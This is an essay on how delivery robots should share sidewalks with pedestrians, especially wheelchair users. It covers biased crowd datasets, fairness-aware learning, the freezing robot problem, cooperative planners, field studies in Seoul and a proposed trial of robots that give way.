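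The method also can't distinguish between motives that lead to the same movement. Kathuria and colleagues note that several reward functions can explain any set of demonstrations. The assumption about probabilities helps the computer choose one, but that one may not be the true one. A man might take the same wide path around a wheelchair user because he wants to leave her room or because he is uncomfortable around disabled people.

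### The people missing from the recordings

Many studies of how pedestrians move still rely mainly on two small datasets, ETH and UCY. Together they contain about 41 minutes of recordings and 1,436 paths, according to Marpally and colleagues. If 1 or 2 percent of those paths belonged to wheelchair users, that would be 14 to 29 paths, which isn't much to learn from.

ACME is far larger, with about 72,000 human-checked paths from five countries, but seven of its eight sites were university campuses and the eighth was a science museum. The basic record of each person's path consists of an identification number, a starting frame and a series of coordinates, so researchers can't use it to pick out wheelchair users. They could go back to the images and add labels, but privacy rules led three of the sites to mask people's whole bodies. Marpally and colleagues compare ACME with 18 earlier datasets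 by features such as location and number of countries, but not by whether they record mobility aids.

Datasets for self-driving cars have a similar gap. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, labelled more than 90,000 people in six widely used datasets and found wheelchair users and children "extremely underrepresented". At least one of the six, nuImages, already had a label for wheelchairs. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset made for detecting vulnerable road users, has no wheelchair label. Its 34,866 labelled objects are pedestrians, cyclists, e-scooter riders, bicycles and e-scooters.

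A model trained on one group of people can be quite wrong about another. Marpally and colleagues trained several prediction models on the older ETH and UCY datasets and tested them on ACME. The newest model's average error was 0.21 metres on the older datasets and 0.54 metres for moving pedestrians in ACME. Most of the people in ACME were presumably walking, like those in the older recordings, so the error for someone in a powered wheelchair could easily be larger.

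Even a dataset that included wheelchair users in their true proportion could mislead a robot. In the earlier curb-ramp example, the robot lost 8 units by moving and a wheelchair user lost 20 if it stayed. Suppose a person on foot loses only 2, because he can step over the curb, and that 98% of the people who come to the ramp are on foot. The average loss is then 0.98 × 2 + 0.02 × 20 = 2.36. A robot that has learned a single loss for everybody will use 2.36 each time. If it gives bystanders' losses the same weight as its own (λ = 1), it will stay on the ramp because 2.36 is less than 8, even when the person in front of it is a wheelchair user who will lose 20.

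More data of the same kind wouldn't help, since a million encounters would only confirm the average. Raising λ above about 3.4 would make the robot move for everyone. The table shows what would happen over 100 encounters under three policies.

| Policy | Robot's loss | Loss to people on foot | Loss to wheelchair users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0 | 196 | 40 | 236 |
| Always move | 800 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
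| Move only for wheelchair users | 16 | 196 | 0 | 212 |

Moving only for wheelchair users has the lowest total, but that total is only 24 units below the 236 for always staying. An engineer who judged the robot by its total might not think recognising wheelchairs was worth the trouble, even though moving for the two wheelchair users would remove their entire loss.

### What people accept from a machine

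Recordings of pedestrians show how people treat one another, but a delivery robot may lose more by giving way than a pedestrian does. A woman standing on a curb ramp will normally step off it when someone in a wheelchair approaches. Suppose she loses 1 unit by moving and spares the other person 20. An observer can conclude only that λ, the weight she gives the other person's interests relative to her own, is at least 0.05. A robot that loses 8 units by moving would need a λ above 0.4 to do the same. She might well have given up 8 units too, but watching people do such small favours can't show whether she would.

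People may also apply different norms to machines than to each other. *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?* (Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 116 online workers in the United States and Canada about a self-driving golf cart in places such as shopping malls and airports. Participants clearly preferred to pass another person on the right, but they showed no significant preference for either side when a lone pedestrian met the cart head-on. When the cart encountered a group, they tended to want it to follow traffic rules, for example by overtaking on the left.

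These people seem to have expected the cart to behave like a vehicle on a road, although it was driving where people walk. A golf cart carries passengers and can go 9.5 miles per hour, so people might expect a small delivery robot to behave more like a pedestrian. To find out, someone would have to ask people or watch them around a delivery robot.

For similar reasons, Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, prefer the term "socially aware navigation" to "social navigation" because the first term doesn't imply that robots must move exactly as people do. They define a socially aware robot as one that minimizes disturbance and may have to compromise its own task to resolve a conflict. This standard is reasonable, but they reached it by thinking about what robots should do, and pedestrians in a hurry don't always meet it.

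### Why people step aside

One solution is to record people around real robots, as Pelikan and colleagues did. They concluded that the robots get through largely because the people there work to make room for them. In a recording of positions alone, that work appears only as a path that bends around a robot, and a learning system could easily and wrongly treat it as a sign of willingness.

Suppose 90% of pedestrians step aside when a robot comes up behind them. The ratio of 9 to 1 is about e^2.2, so the method assigns stepping aside a burden 2.2 units lower than staying put. If staying put has a burden of 3 because the robot makes people nervous, stepping aside has a burden of 0.8. If staying put has a burden of 10 because people are afraid of being hit, stepping aside has a serious burden of 7.8. Pedestrians take the same paths in both cases. An engineer who carelessly assumed that staying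 put was no burden would get −2.2 for stepping aside and conclude that people enjoy it.

Golchoubian and colleagues' survey suggests that fear can play a large part in why pedestrians give way. In one scenario, the cart was stuck behind a pedestrian who had other people on one side and pylons on the other. Most participants who imagined being that pedestrian said they would clear a path for the cart. When explaining why, seven mentioned feeling uncomfortable or anxious about being followed, six mentioned the risk of getting hit, and seven mentioned letting a faster vehicle overtake. Only two said the cart had the right of way.

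Other participants imagined riding in the cart. Although they had the most to gain from a clear path, they mostly wanted the cart to stay behind the pedestrian until there was room, and in 11 explanations they said that it shouldn't rely on people getting out of its way. A ceiling camera would have recorded pedestrians politely making way for the cart, but not the passengers' view that it should wait.

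A robot that learns from its own encounters could make this worse. When people step aside, the robot learns that it can keep going, which gives the next people even more reason to step aside. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes the common precaution of training the robot among simulated pedestrians who can't perceive it. Because these pedestrians never yield, the robot can't learn to force them to, but it also can't learn from them what real people mind.

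Recordings of robots that ask people to move raise a similar problem. Some of the robots in ACME could say "Excuse me", "Attention, robot here" or "Please give way" when their operators pressed a button. Operators who drove the robots from a distance used speech much more than those who walked along holding a suitcase-shaped robot. Marpally and colleagues attribute this to the remote drivers having less control. A robot that learned from these recordings might therefore ask people to move as often as a driver who was struggling to steer.

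### Customs that are unfair

Even if a robot could read people's motives perfectly, some of the behaviour it learned would be wrong to copy. People hurry past a slow walker, cut in front of a child, or cross the street to avoid a homeless man. Hurtado, Londoño and Valada (2021), in *From Learning to Relearning*, argue that robots which imitate human behaviour can repeat and amplify this kind of discrimination. Learning can also introduce new bias, because an algorithm may rely on race, age or gender if that makes its task easier.

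Their remedy has two stages. In the first, which they call learning, developers teach the robot social norms, such as those about personal space. In the second, relearning, which continues after deployment, the robot checks its own decisions for systematic bias, gives an early warning if it finds any, and updates its navigation model. They work through three cases in which robots provide services or care.

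Hurtado and colleagues also point out that treating everyone the same isn't always fair. They distinguish harmful bias from "positive bias", which takes account of differences between people to avoid disadvantaging them. A robot that moved off a ramp only for wheelchair users would show positive bias. Developers who checked only for unequal treatment might change the robot so that it blocked wheelchair users too.

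The relearning stage is the weaker part of the proposal. The robot needs a measure of unfairness to detect it, but Hurtado and colleagues say that navigation has no standard measure and that a single one would be impractical. The robot also needs to know which group each person belongs to. If it can't tell wheelchair users from people on foot, it can't discover that it delays wheelchair users for longer. Someone must also decide which differences are unfair, and the crowd's behaviour can't settle that because the robot is checking that same behaviour for unfairness.

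Later work has developed the idea without removing this difficulty. *Fairness and Bias in Robot Learning* (2022), an overview, presents relearning as a way to correct a model after its initial training, and calls real-world experiments crucial before deployment. In *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (2023), a separate pre-trained model detects biased behaviour so that the robot can learn to avoid it. This is easier to build than a robot that judges itself, but whoever trains the detector has to decide what counts as bias. The system is also for robots that assist people, who stay long enough to react, whereas a pedestrian may be gone before the robot has any sign that it treated her badly.

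### Asking people and choosing whom to record

The simplest way to find out why people step aside is to ask them, as Golchoubian and colleagues did. But their participants were looking at sketches, and what people say about a sketch may differ from what they do when a cart is behind them. The demographic questions covered age, gender and country but not disability. Children were the only vulnerable group the survey asked about specifically, and they were the participants' most common concern. A survey can therefore have the same gap as the recordings, because a random sample of 116 people would include only one or two wheelchair users.

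*Accessibility for Whom?* (2025) avoids this by concentrating on people with mobility aids. It uses street images to survey users of walking canes, walkers, mobility scooters, manual wheelchairs and motorised wheelchairs about sidewalk barriers, treating each as a separate group. A similar survey about robots could give a planner a separate penalty for each group. The study left out white canes because participants had to judge the images by eye, so researchers would need another method for blind people. People might also exaggerate their losses if they knew that a robot would act on their answers, as Fickinger and colleagues' work on misrepresentation suggests.

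Researchers can also choose more carefully what to record. For *Universal Navigation Interface* (2026), people collected 10.8 hours of navigation data while pushing a rollator, a walking frame with wheels. They used curb cuts, ramps and lifts, and never carried the device over stairs or uncut curbs. When one collector's planned stop had no accessible exit, the collector stayed on the train until the next station that had one. The recordings include 169 crossings and 49 lift rides, and would be useful for teaching a robot which routes wheels can follow. They are much less useful for learning how a blocked route affects someone who depends on wheels, because the collectors avoided such routes and did not have to be disabled to do the task.

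Recording more wheelchair users wouldn't by itself produce good behaviour at the ramp. If they made up half the data, the average loss would be 11, and a robot that used one loss value for everybody would move every time. That would protect wheelchair users, but the robot would also give up 8 units each time it moved for someone on foot, sparing that person a loss of only 2. To respond to the person in front of it, the robot needs different loss values for different people and some way to tell them apart.

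### Recognising a wheelchair

Let p be the robot's estimate of the probability that the person approaching the ramp uses a wheelchair. At λ = 1, the robot should move if p is above one third, because the expected loss from staying, 20p + 2(1 − p), then exceeds 8.

Current software might not manage even that reliably. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, filmed people with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot, trained seven detection systems on most of the images and tested them on 5,156 others. The best scored 49.5% on a standard measure that combines finding people, placing them accurately in the image and sorting them correctly into nine categories. The test was hard in some ways, since the software had to distinguish someone pushing an empty wheelchair from someone pushing an occupied one, while a robot at a ramp could move for either. But the camera was on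 a pole four metres high and had a much clearer view than a knee-high robot would have on a busy corner.

Liu and colleagues believe PMMA is the first public dataset of its type from a real outdoor setting. The people in it were graduate student volunteers acting out scenarios, and none of them used a mobility aid in daily life. They had all agreed to be filmed, which solved the problem of consent, but a student who has just sat down in a wheelchair probably doesn't move like someone who has used one for twenty years. A system that learned to predict movement from these videos could make wrong predictions about the people it was meant to help.

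Labels can be unreliable too. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification in Accessible Automated Vehicle Applications* (2026) excluded 75 of PMMA's images after checkers judged that wheelchairs labelled as self-propelled were powered. The difference matters at a curb, because a powered chair is usually much heavier and harder to lift. Pairs of annotators labelling the benchmark's own photographs agreed perfectly on whether a chair was occupied and well on its type. They agreed barely more often than chance would predict on whether something was partly hiding the chair, which will often be the case for a robot among pedestrians.

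Privacy is a further problem, because a robot that plans its path differently around disabled people has to classify strangers by disability. The benchmark blurs the faces in its photographs, which protects the people in the published dataset but doesn't stop a robot on the street from classifying passersby. Laser scanners are a partial alternative to cameras. In 2016, *DROW* showed how to detect wheelchairs and walkers from laser distance measurements, without photographing anyone's face. An operator could also delete each label as soon as the encounter ended. But then nobody could check later whether its robots had delayed wheelchair users more than others, and the relearning that Hurtado and colleagues propose would have no data.

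Some people who would find it hard to get around a robot don't use any device that it could recognise. Someone with heart failure or severe arthritis may look like any other pedestrian from a distance. A rule against robots waiting on ramps would protect these people without the robot having to recognise them. Setting separate penalties for inconveniencing different groups of pedestrians is more useful for smaller decisions, such as how much room to leave when passing a person with a walker.

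### Designing with disabled people

Disabled people can help decide such things before a company trains or deploys a robot. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*, tried this in three stages, all by video call. They interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities, then eight roboticists, four from companies and four from universities. Finally, they held four workshops, each pairing a disabled person with a roboticist to design an accessible robot for public spaces.

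In the first interviews, participants watched a video of a working delivery robot and discussed eight aspects of its design. They compared a robot based on FedEx's Roxo, nearly 1.5 metres in its largest dimension, with one the size of Starship's, less than half that. They also compared a single robot with a group of three, and a robot that steered around a pedestrian with one that stopped. Whether a robot should steer or stop is especially hard to learn from watching a crowd, because people on foot rarely have to choose between stopping dead in front of a wheelchair and swerving around it.

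The disabled participants felt that robots would make them compete for space on the sidewalk. Their complaint is partly about delay but also about who the sidewalk is for. No recording of people's paths would show this, because someone who loses a contest for space can leave exactly the same track as someone who gladly gives it up.

The roboticists said problems often arise because companies deal with accessibility only after something goes wrong. In Pittsburgh, for example, the university paused Starship's tests only after Ackerman had been stuck in the road. Both groups thought accessibility should be part of the design from the start. In the workshops they worked on robots that would serve the public, and the proposals for snow-clearing robots that Carnegie Mellon later publicised appear to have come from this project.

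The study was small, and fifteen interviews can't establish that the penalty for a blocked ramp is 20 units rather than 15. The disabled interviewees were 32.5 years old on average, while many people who use walkers and wheelchairs are over 65. The interviewees responded to videos and pictures, and a robot can seem more or less threatening when it is a metre away. The roboticists averaged 28, so probably few of them had the final say over what their employers built.

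They can establish that it is the wrong place for a robot to wait, and a designer needs to know that before choosing any weights. The disabled participants in a design process could set rules of this kind and decide the largest burden a robot may place on anyone. Engineers could then use recordings of crowds for the many small matters where people mainly need to coordinate, such as which side to pass on or when to slow down at a blind corner. If the robot learned a slightly odd custom in these matters, it would annoy people but would be unlikely to leave anyone stuck in the road. The company would still have to accept the participants' rules when those rules slowed its deliveries, and a workshop cannot force it to.

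## Whether robots that give way can still do their work

A company that agrees to let disabled people set rules for its robots will want to know how many deliveries it would lose by following them. If giving way adds a minute to each trip, an operator could put pedestrians first and stay in business. If a robot that always gives way never reaches its destination on a busy street, strict priority for pedestrians would in effect ban robots there. Some people who favor strict priority would accept that ban. Those who prefer to weigh both sides' interests would see the lost deliveries as a reason to ask pedestrians to make some room.

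Whether a robot that gives way can still do its work depends a lot on how busy the street is. Suppose a robot must cross a stream of people leaving a station and needs a clear gap of 4 seconds. If people pass at random at a rate of q per second, the average wait is (e^(4q) − 1)/q − 4 seconds. Traffic engineers have long used this formula for pedestrians waiting to cross a road.

| People passing per minute | Average wait |
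|---|---|
| 6 | 1 second |
| 30 | 9 seconds |
| 60 | 50 seconds |
| 90 | 4 minutes 24 seconds |

Real pedestrians often walk in groups, which leaves longer gaps, so actual waits would probably be shorter. Still, a rule that barely delays a robot in a suburb could stop it completely outside a station at rush hour.

### When every path looks unsafe

Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the extreme case, the "freezing robot problem", in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). When a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classes every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive manoeuvres. *Frozone* (2020) adds that the robot may swing back and forth indefinitely, which can end in a collision.

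A robot can get stuck when its planner treats people as moving obstacles and predicts each one's path separately. Each prediction becomes less certain the further ahead it goes. Suppose a man is walking down the middle of a corridor 3 metres wide, and the uncertainty about his position grows by half a metre to each side every second. After three seconds he could be anywhere across the corridor. A planner that avoids everywhere he might be has no path left, although he will take up only about half a metre of the width.

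Trautman and Krause concluded that uncertainty about where people will walk had little to do with why robots freeze in crowds, so better predictions would do little to help. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats the argument that even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly could freeze. If five people walk abreast down a corridor and keep going straight, they leave no gap for the robot. People get through such crowds because others shift slightly as they approach.

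### Planning on people making room

The proposed cure is to predict the paths of the robot and the people together. The software starts with a separate forecast for each of them. It then multiplies the probability of any combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α e^(−d/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets how much room they tend to keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly they avoid each other. The factor is close to 1 when they are far apart and falls towards 1 − α as they get closer, so combinations with near-collisions become unlikely. The software picks the most probable combination, and the robot follows its own path in it. The other paths can include people steering around the robot, so the software can find a way through a crowd that has not yet left a gap.

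Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in a university cafeteria at lunchtime (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). The robot had to travel six metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Over about three months it completed 488 runs, some under human control and the rest with one of four planners. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was managing to avoid a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

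| How the robot chose its path | Unsafe runs | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting each person separately | 63% | Often crept along the walls |
| Expecting cooperation | 28% | About as quick as the planner in the next row |
| Expecting cooperation and guessing people's destinations | 19% | Nearly as quick as a human driver at most densities |
| Going straight ahead and slowing for people | 0% | Stopped above 0.55 people per square metre |
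| Human with a remote control | 0% | Best at every density |

Only 19% of the cooperative planner's runs were unsafe, compared with 63% of the first planner's, partly because more of its runs happened to be in thin crowds. Based on the published counts, about 32% of its runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds as the first planner, which is still about half the first planner's rate.

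The planner that slowed for everyone comes closest to strict priority. It never endangered anyone, but it couldn't get through a dense crowd. Trautman and colleagues had deliberately kept it simple, and it could only go forward. A cautious robot that could steer around people might have done better.

The researchers wrote that the cooperative robot succeeded because it "elicited cooperation". Its progress depended on diners changing course for it, which some people can't do. The formula uses the same α and h for everyone, so it doesn't distinguish a student who can sidestep from a wheelchair user at the edge of a sidewalk. Suppose a robot and a pedestrian need a metre between them and the software plans for each to move half a metre. If the pedestrian is blind and doesn't know the robot is there, he won't step aside, and the software may not adjust until the robot is so close that it has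 to brake right in front of him.

An engineer could limit how much help a plan relies on. For example, the software could reject any plan that requires somebody to move more than 20 centimetres, and assume that wheelchair users won't move at all. This would fit the version of strict priority that allows trivial inconveniences. The robot would have to wait more often, and the rule would protect wheelchair users only if the software recognised them.

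### Yielding and progress in recent tests

Newer planners can keep moving in much denser crowds, but not always safely. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space three metres square, then tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in more than 99% of runs but collided with someone in about 14%, a rate that would be unacceptable on a sidewalk. Planners that calculated safe speeds geometrically tended to stay safe but froze much more often.

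The training method also contains an ethical choice. Zhang and colleagues reduced the penalty for coming close to each person as the crowd grew denser, so that the total penalty wouldn't outweigh the robot's goal. This is partly reasonable, because people accept less personal space in a crowd. But someone with a walker needs as much room to turn in a crowd as anywhere else.

In *SNAP* (2026), a robot's success rate fell from 82.0% with 10 simulated pedestrians to 73.2% with 16, over 500 runs at each setting. The pedestrians moved at 0.5 to 0.8 metres per second, about half of normal walking pace. Increasing their speed caused more trouble than adding more of them, probably because the robot could see only about two and a half metres in each direction. People on a real sidewalk usually walk faster, which would make it harder for the robot.

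Giving way by passing behind people also seems to add little time when there is space. In *SHINE*, Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues (2024) used recordings of pedestrians to teach a robot which way around people a human would go. In a room with five volunteers, the robot passed behind people 67% of the time when it could pass either in front or behind, compared with 40% for a planner that favoured faster paths. The room held about one person per ten square metres, so there was usually another way around. In separate simulations of a corridor with 12 pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 98% of runs, compared with 74% for a simpler planner, and took only 0.3% longer on average.

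*HiCrowd* (2026) reduces conflict by having the robot join a stream of people going its way. Some of its tests replayed recorded pedestrians who could not react to the robot, a good check on whether a planner relies on people to move. Several planners that had learned by trial and error collided more often in these tests, while HiCrowd kept a higher success rate. HiCrowd also froze least often in every setting, and its small detours shortened its journeys overall. These results are encouraging for strict priority, but a robot can follow a stream only if one is going its way.

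Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, found a trade-off between comfort and speed when 32 volunteers walked past a robot in a hallway. A steering method that took account of how soon the robot and the person would meet kept an average minimum distance of 0.99 metres and had a median comfort rating of 4 out of 5, compared with 0.73 metres and 3 for a method that did not, but it was slower. Volunteers were even more comfortable when a person secretly drove the robot at a steady 1.4 metres per second, which was faster. Jafari and colleagues think the smoother movement explains this. If so, some of the speed that robots appear to lose by being considerate is lost to clumsy steering.

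Freezing remains a problem for robots on sidewalks. *From Imitation to Alignment* (2026) describes a robot that stopped repeatedly in a narrow space with pedestrians and other robots until someone intervened. At a crosswalk, the robot stayed still while a pedestrian was nearby, although it could have edged forward or moved to a better position.

### Two weeks behind delivery robots in Seoul

Commercial robots can also get through by asking people to move. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2025) walked with delivery robots through their weekday shifts for a week in each of two districts of Seoul, a central area with about 650,000 commuters and visitors a day and a quieter district of offices and homes on the outskirts. Robots had worked in both for more than a year, so the novelty had worn off. The researchers took notes and interviewed people along the routes, including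 street cleaners, couriers, shopkeepers and office workers.

The robots rarely moved aside. They sounded a car horn or played a polite female voice saying, "Hello, I'm delivering. Let me pass by," and people gave way. In the central district, people walked fast, looking ahead and often on the phone, and many noticed the knee-high robots only at the last moment.

A robot honked or spoke only when a person blocked its path, not when the obstacle was a banner, a box, a dog or another robot. An engineer could defend this because a box can't step aside, but the robot plays the same message to people who can move easily, people who can't, and deaf people who don't hear it.

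At lunchtime the robots often stopped and honked, but they moved smoothly outside peak hours. Office workers heading to lunch complained that a robot was in the way, but some patted it on their way back. Construction workers watching one on a hot afternoon said, "At that speed, the food will spoil." People who spent their working day on the street mostly weren't bothered.

Robots that asked everyone else to move were therefore still slow at the busiest time. An operator will overestimate how much yielding slows deliveries if it compares a yielding robot with one that moves through the lunch crowd without delay. The actual slowdown is unclear because Cheon and Shin did not compare delivery times under different rules.

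The researchers call their findings partial, since their main purpose was to introduce walking with robots as a research method. They advise other researchers to follow robots for their full working hours, go out in teams, learn local customs and take notes on a phone rather than in a notebook, which made people suspect an investigation. They do not recommend a particular way for robots to ask for passage.

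### Help from passers-by

Robots also depend on people when they get stuck. A 2022 study by Dobrosovestnova, Schwaninger and Weiss described passers-by helping to free delivery robots caught in snow in Tallinn, Estonia. *Walking with Robots* calls this an extreme form of "accommodation work", the effort people make to fit a robot into a shared space, and reports the argument that the robots' cuteness encourages people to help. According to Han and colleagues, the Tallinn study also raised the ethical problem of people working unpaid for delivery companies.

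Each act of help is small, and people may enjoy it, but it can save the operator money. If one trip in 50 ended in a snowdrift and sending an employee cost $30, strangers who freed every robot would save the company an average of 60 cents per delivery. People can decline to help, so this burden is easier to justify than the one a robot forces on someone by blocking their way.

The bigger problem arises when nobody helps a stuck robot. If it is on the only cleared path, it blocks a wheelchair user who can neither lift it nor go through the snow around it. Two of the disabled people Han and colleagues interviewed wanted a way to contact the operator. They also thought the robot should tell bystanders how to switch it off and move it safely, since the operator might not answer. These instructions would clear the path sooner only if someone strong enough to move the robot was there.

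### People who block robots on purpose

The concern that people will take advantage of a vehicle that reliably gives way has less force for small delivery robots than for self-driving cars. The planning scholar Adam Millard-Ball argued in 2018 that pedestrians who know a self-driving car will stop can step in front of it whenever they like, but stepping in front of a small delivery robot is already fairly safe. Letting pedestrians go first is also the purpose of strict priority. Someone who wants to stop the delivery, like the protester in Philadelphia, is a different problem.

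According to Caltech, people in the cafeteria generally ignored Trautman's robot while it moved with purpose, but when it paused, some harassed it, and a crowd could gather and trap it. People sometimes tried to force it into a corner. In one run, the robot turned on the spot to look for a clear path, and a patron kept moving to stay in front of it.

These stories suggest that standing still attracts attention, but a robot can give way without standing still. One that moves aside early and carries on might have less trouble than one that stops and waits. The stories also all involve one unusual robot on one campus. In Pittsburgh, most of the incidents on the city's list were things people did to robots, such as kicking them, but the list doesn't include what the robots were doing beforehand.

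Robots that block people's way may also provoke them. One wheelchair user told Han and colleagues that if a robot was in his way, he might "knock it over". If that reaction is common, giving way could prevent some vandalism.

A robot that gives way could still do its work despite occasional pranks. If someone delayed the robot by ten minutes on one trip in 200, the average delivery would take three seconds longer. Serious damage would be a bigger problem, but people can damage a robot whether or not it gives way.

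### Giving way without becoming an obstacle

To yield, a robot has to leave people the space they need, early enough for them to use it. Stopping isn't always enough, and three of Han and colleagues' interviewees worried that a robot would stop right where their wheelchairs were heading. Steering around a stopped robot takes effort and precision, especially in a manual chair. Some interviewees wanted a button or voice command that would send a robot off the sidewalk.

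People can also find it hard to tell why a robot has stopped. Trautman and colleagues point out that they may wonder whether it is switched off or waiting for them. *Walking with Robots* discusses the "halting problem", which researchers have described in self-driving cars and robots. A vehicle stops for no obvious reason, others stop because they don't know what it will do, and it may start again at the same moment they do, so everyone loses time, including the operator.

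More robots can make this worse. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026), which examines how groups of robots should behave in emergency evacuations, notes that robots that all stop in a narrow corridor become obstacles. Even if they pull over to the walls, they take up space unless there are recesses to wait in. The same problem arises on a narrow sidewalk, where robots could wait in a driveway or a gap between planters.

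Some planners avoid last-minute stops by acting sooner. *Look Further* (2026) describes methods that move a robot aside to make room for pedestrians, and one that encourages larger adjustments early. The robot may travel slightly further, but people have more time to see where it is going.

### Routes, hours and remote drivers

An operator can also prevent many conflicts. Few cost figures are public, but rough calculations help compare the options.

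*Frozone* steers a robot around places where pedestrians are likely to trap it, and an operator could also route robots around whole streets. A detour of 100 metres takes about 70 seconds at walking pace. In the station example, the detour would be quicker than waiting if more than about 66 people passed each minute. Avoiding the busiest streets could therefore help the operator as well as the people there.

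Changing the hours is harder for restaurants. The Seoul robots moved smoothly outside peak times, but a company that stopped them at lunchtime would lose the lunch orders. Parcels and some groceries could wait until the afternoon without much trouble.

Smaller robots leave more room. Han and colleagues' interviewees thought large robots were more frightening and more likely to block the way, but they also thought a wheelchair user might not notice a small one until it was close. Smaller robots also carry less, so a company might need more of them, and 14 of the 15 interviewees reacted badly to a picture of several robots together.

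A company can also choose better places for robots to wait and hand over orders. In the earlier example, keeping a robot two metres back from a curb ramp added two seconds. In Seoul, customers collected their food at fixed points, six in the central district and 31 in the outer one. The customer, who benefits from the delivery, then walks the last few metres, and the company can keep these points away from ramps and narrow stretches. Customers who can't leave home would still need delivery to the door.

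Remote drivers may be the best option for difficult spots, since human drivers beat every planner in the cafeteria. If a driver costs $24 an hour, driving a robot for a whole 30-minute delivery would cost $12, which could easily exceed what the delivery earns. Two minutes of help would cost 80 cents. But many robots would need help at once at lunchtime, so the company would have to hire enough drivers for the peak or leave some robots waiting. A remote driver would also have to rely on cameras and a mobile connection, while the cafeteria drivers could watch the crowd directly.

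### A trial on busy streets

An operator could measure how much yielding hinders its robots' work by running the same robots on the same streets, with their usual software on some days and a yielding version on others. Robots running the yielding version would never honk at people, would always leave room for a wheelchair, and would wait somewhere harmless if they had no clear path. The operator would choose each day's version at random so that differences in weather and crowds evened out.

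The trial should record delivery times, failed deliveries, minutes of remote driving and how crowded each street was. Independent reviewers could use the footage to record who moved aside, whether anyone had to leave the sidewalk, and how often people blocked or damaged robots under each setting. Employees should free stuck robots, because unpaid help from passersby would make the service look cheaper than it is.

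If delivery times have a standard deviation of 8 minutes and the operator wants to detect a 2-minute difference, a common rule of thumb gives 16 × (8/2)², or 256, deliveries under each setting. The trial would need more because deliveries on the same day share conditions. Serve's service in Glendale averaged roughly 256 deliveries a week over its first 18 months, so a similar fleet could probably finish within a couple of months. Rare events, such as a wheelchair user stranded in the road, would still need staged tests.

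A trial of yielding robots must include streets that are crowded at lunchtime, since the operator would learn little from quiet ones. If yielding added only two minutes to a delivery on the crowded streets, the operator could hardly claim that putting pedestrians first makes deliveries impossible. If yielding robots rarely arrived, people who want to weigh pedestrians' interests against the operator's might let robots ask pedestrians for a little room, while those who believe pedestrians should have strict priority would keep robots off those streets until the crowds thinned.
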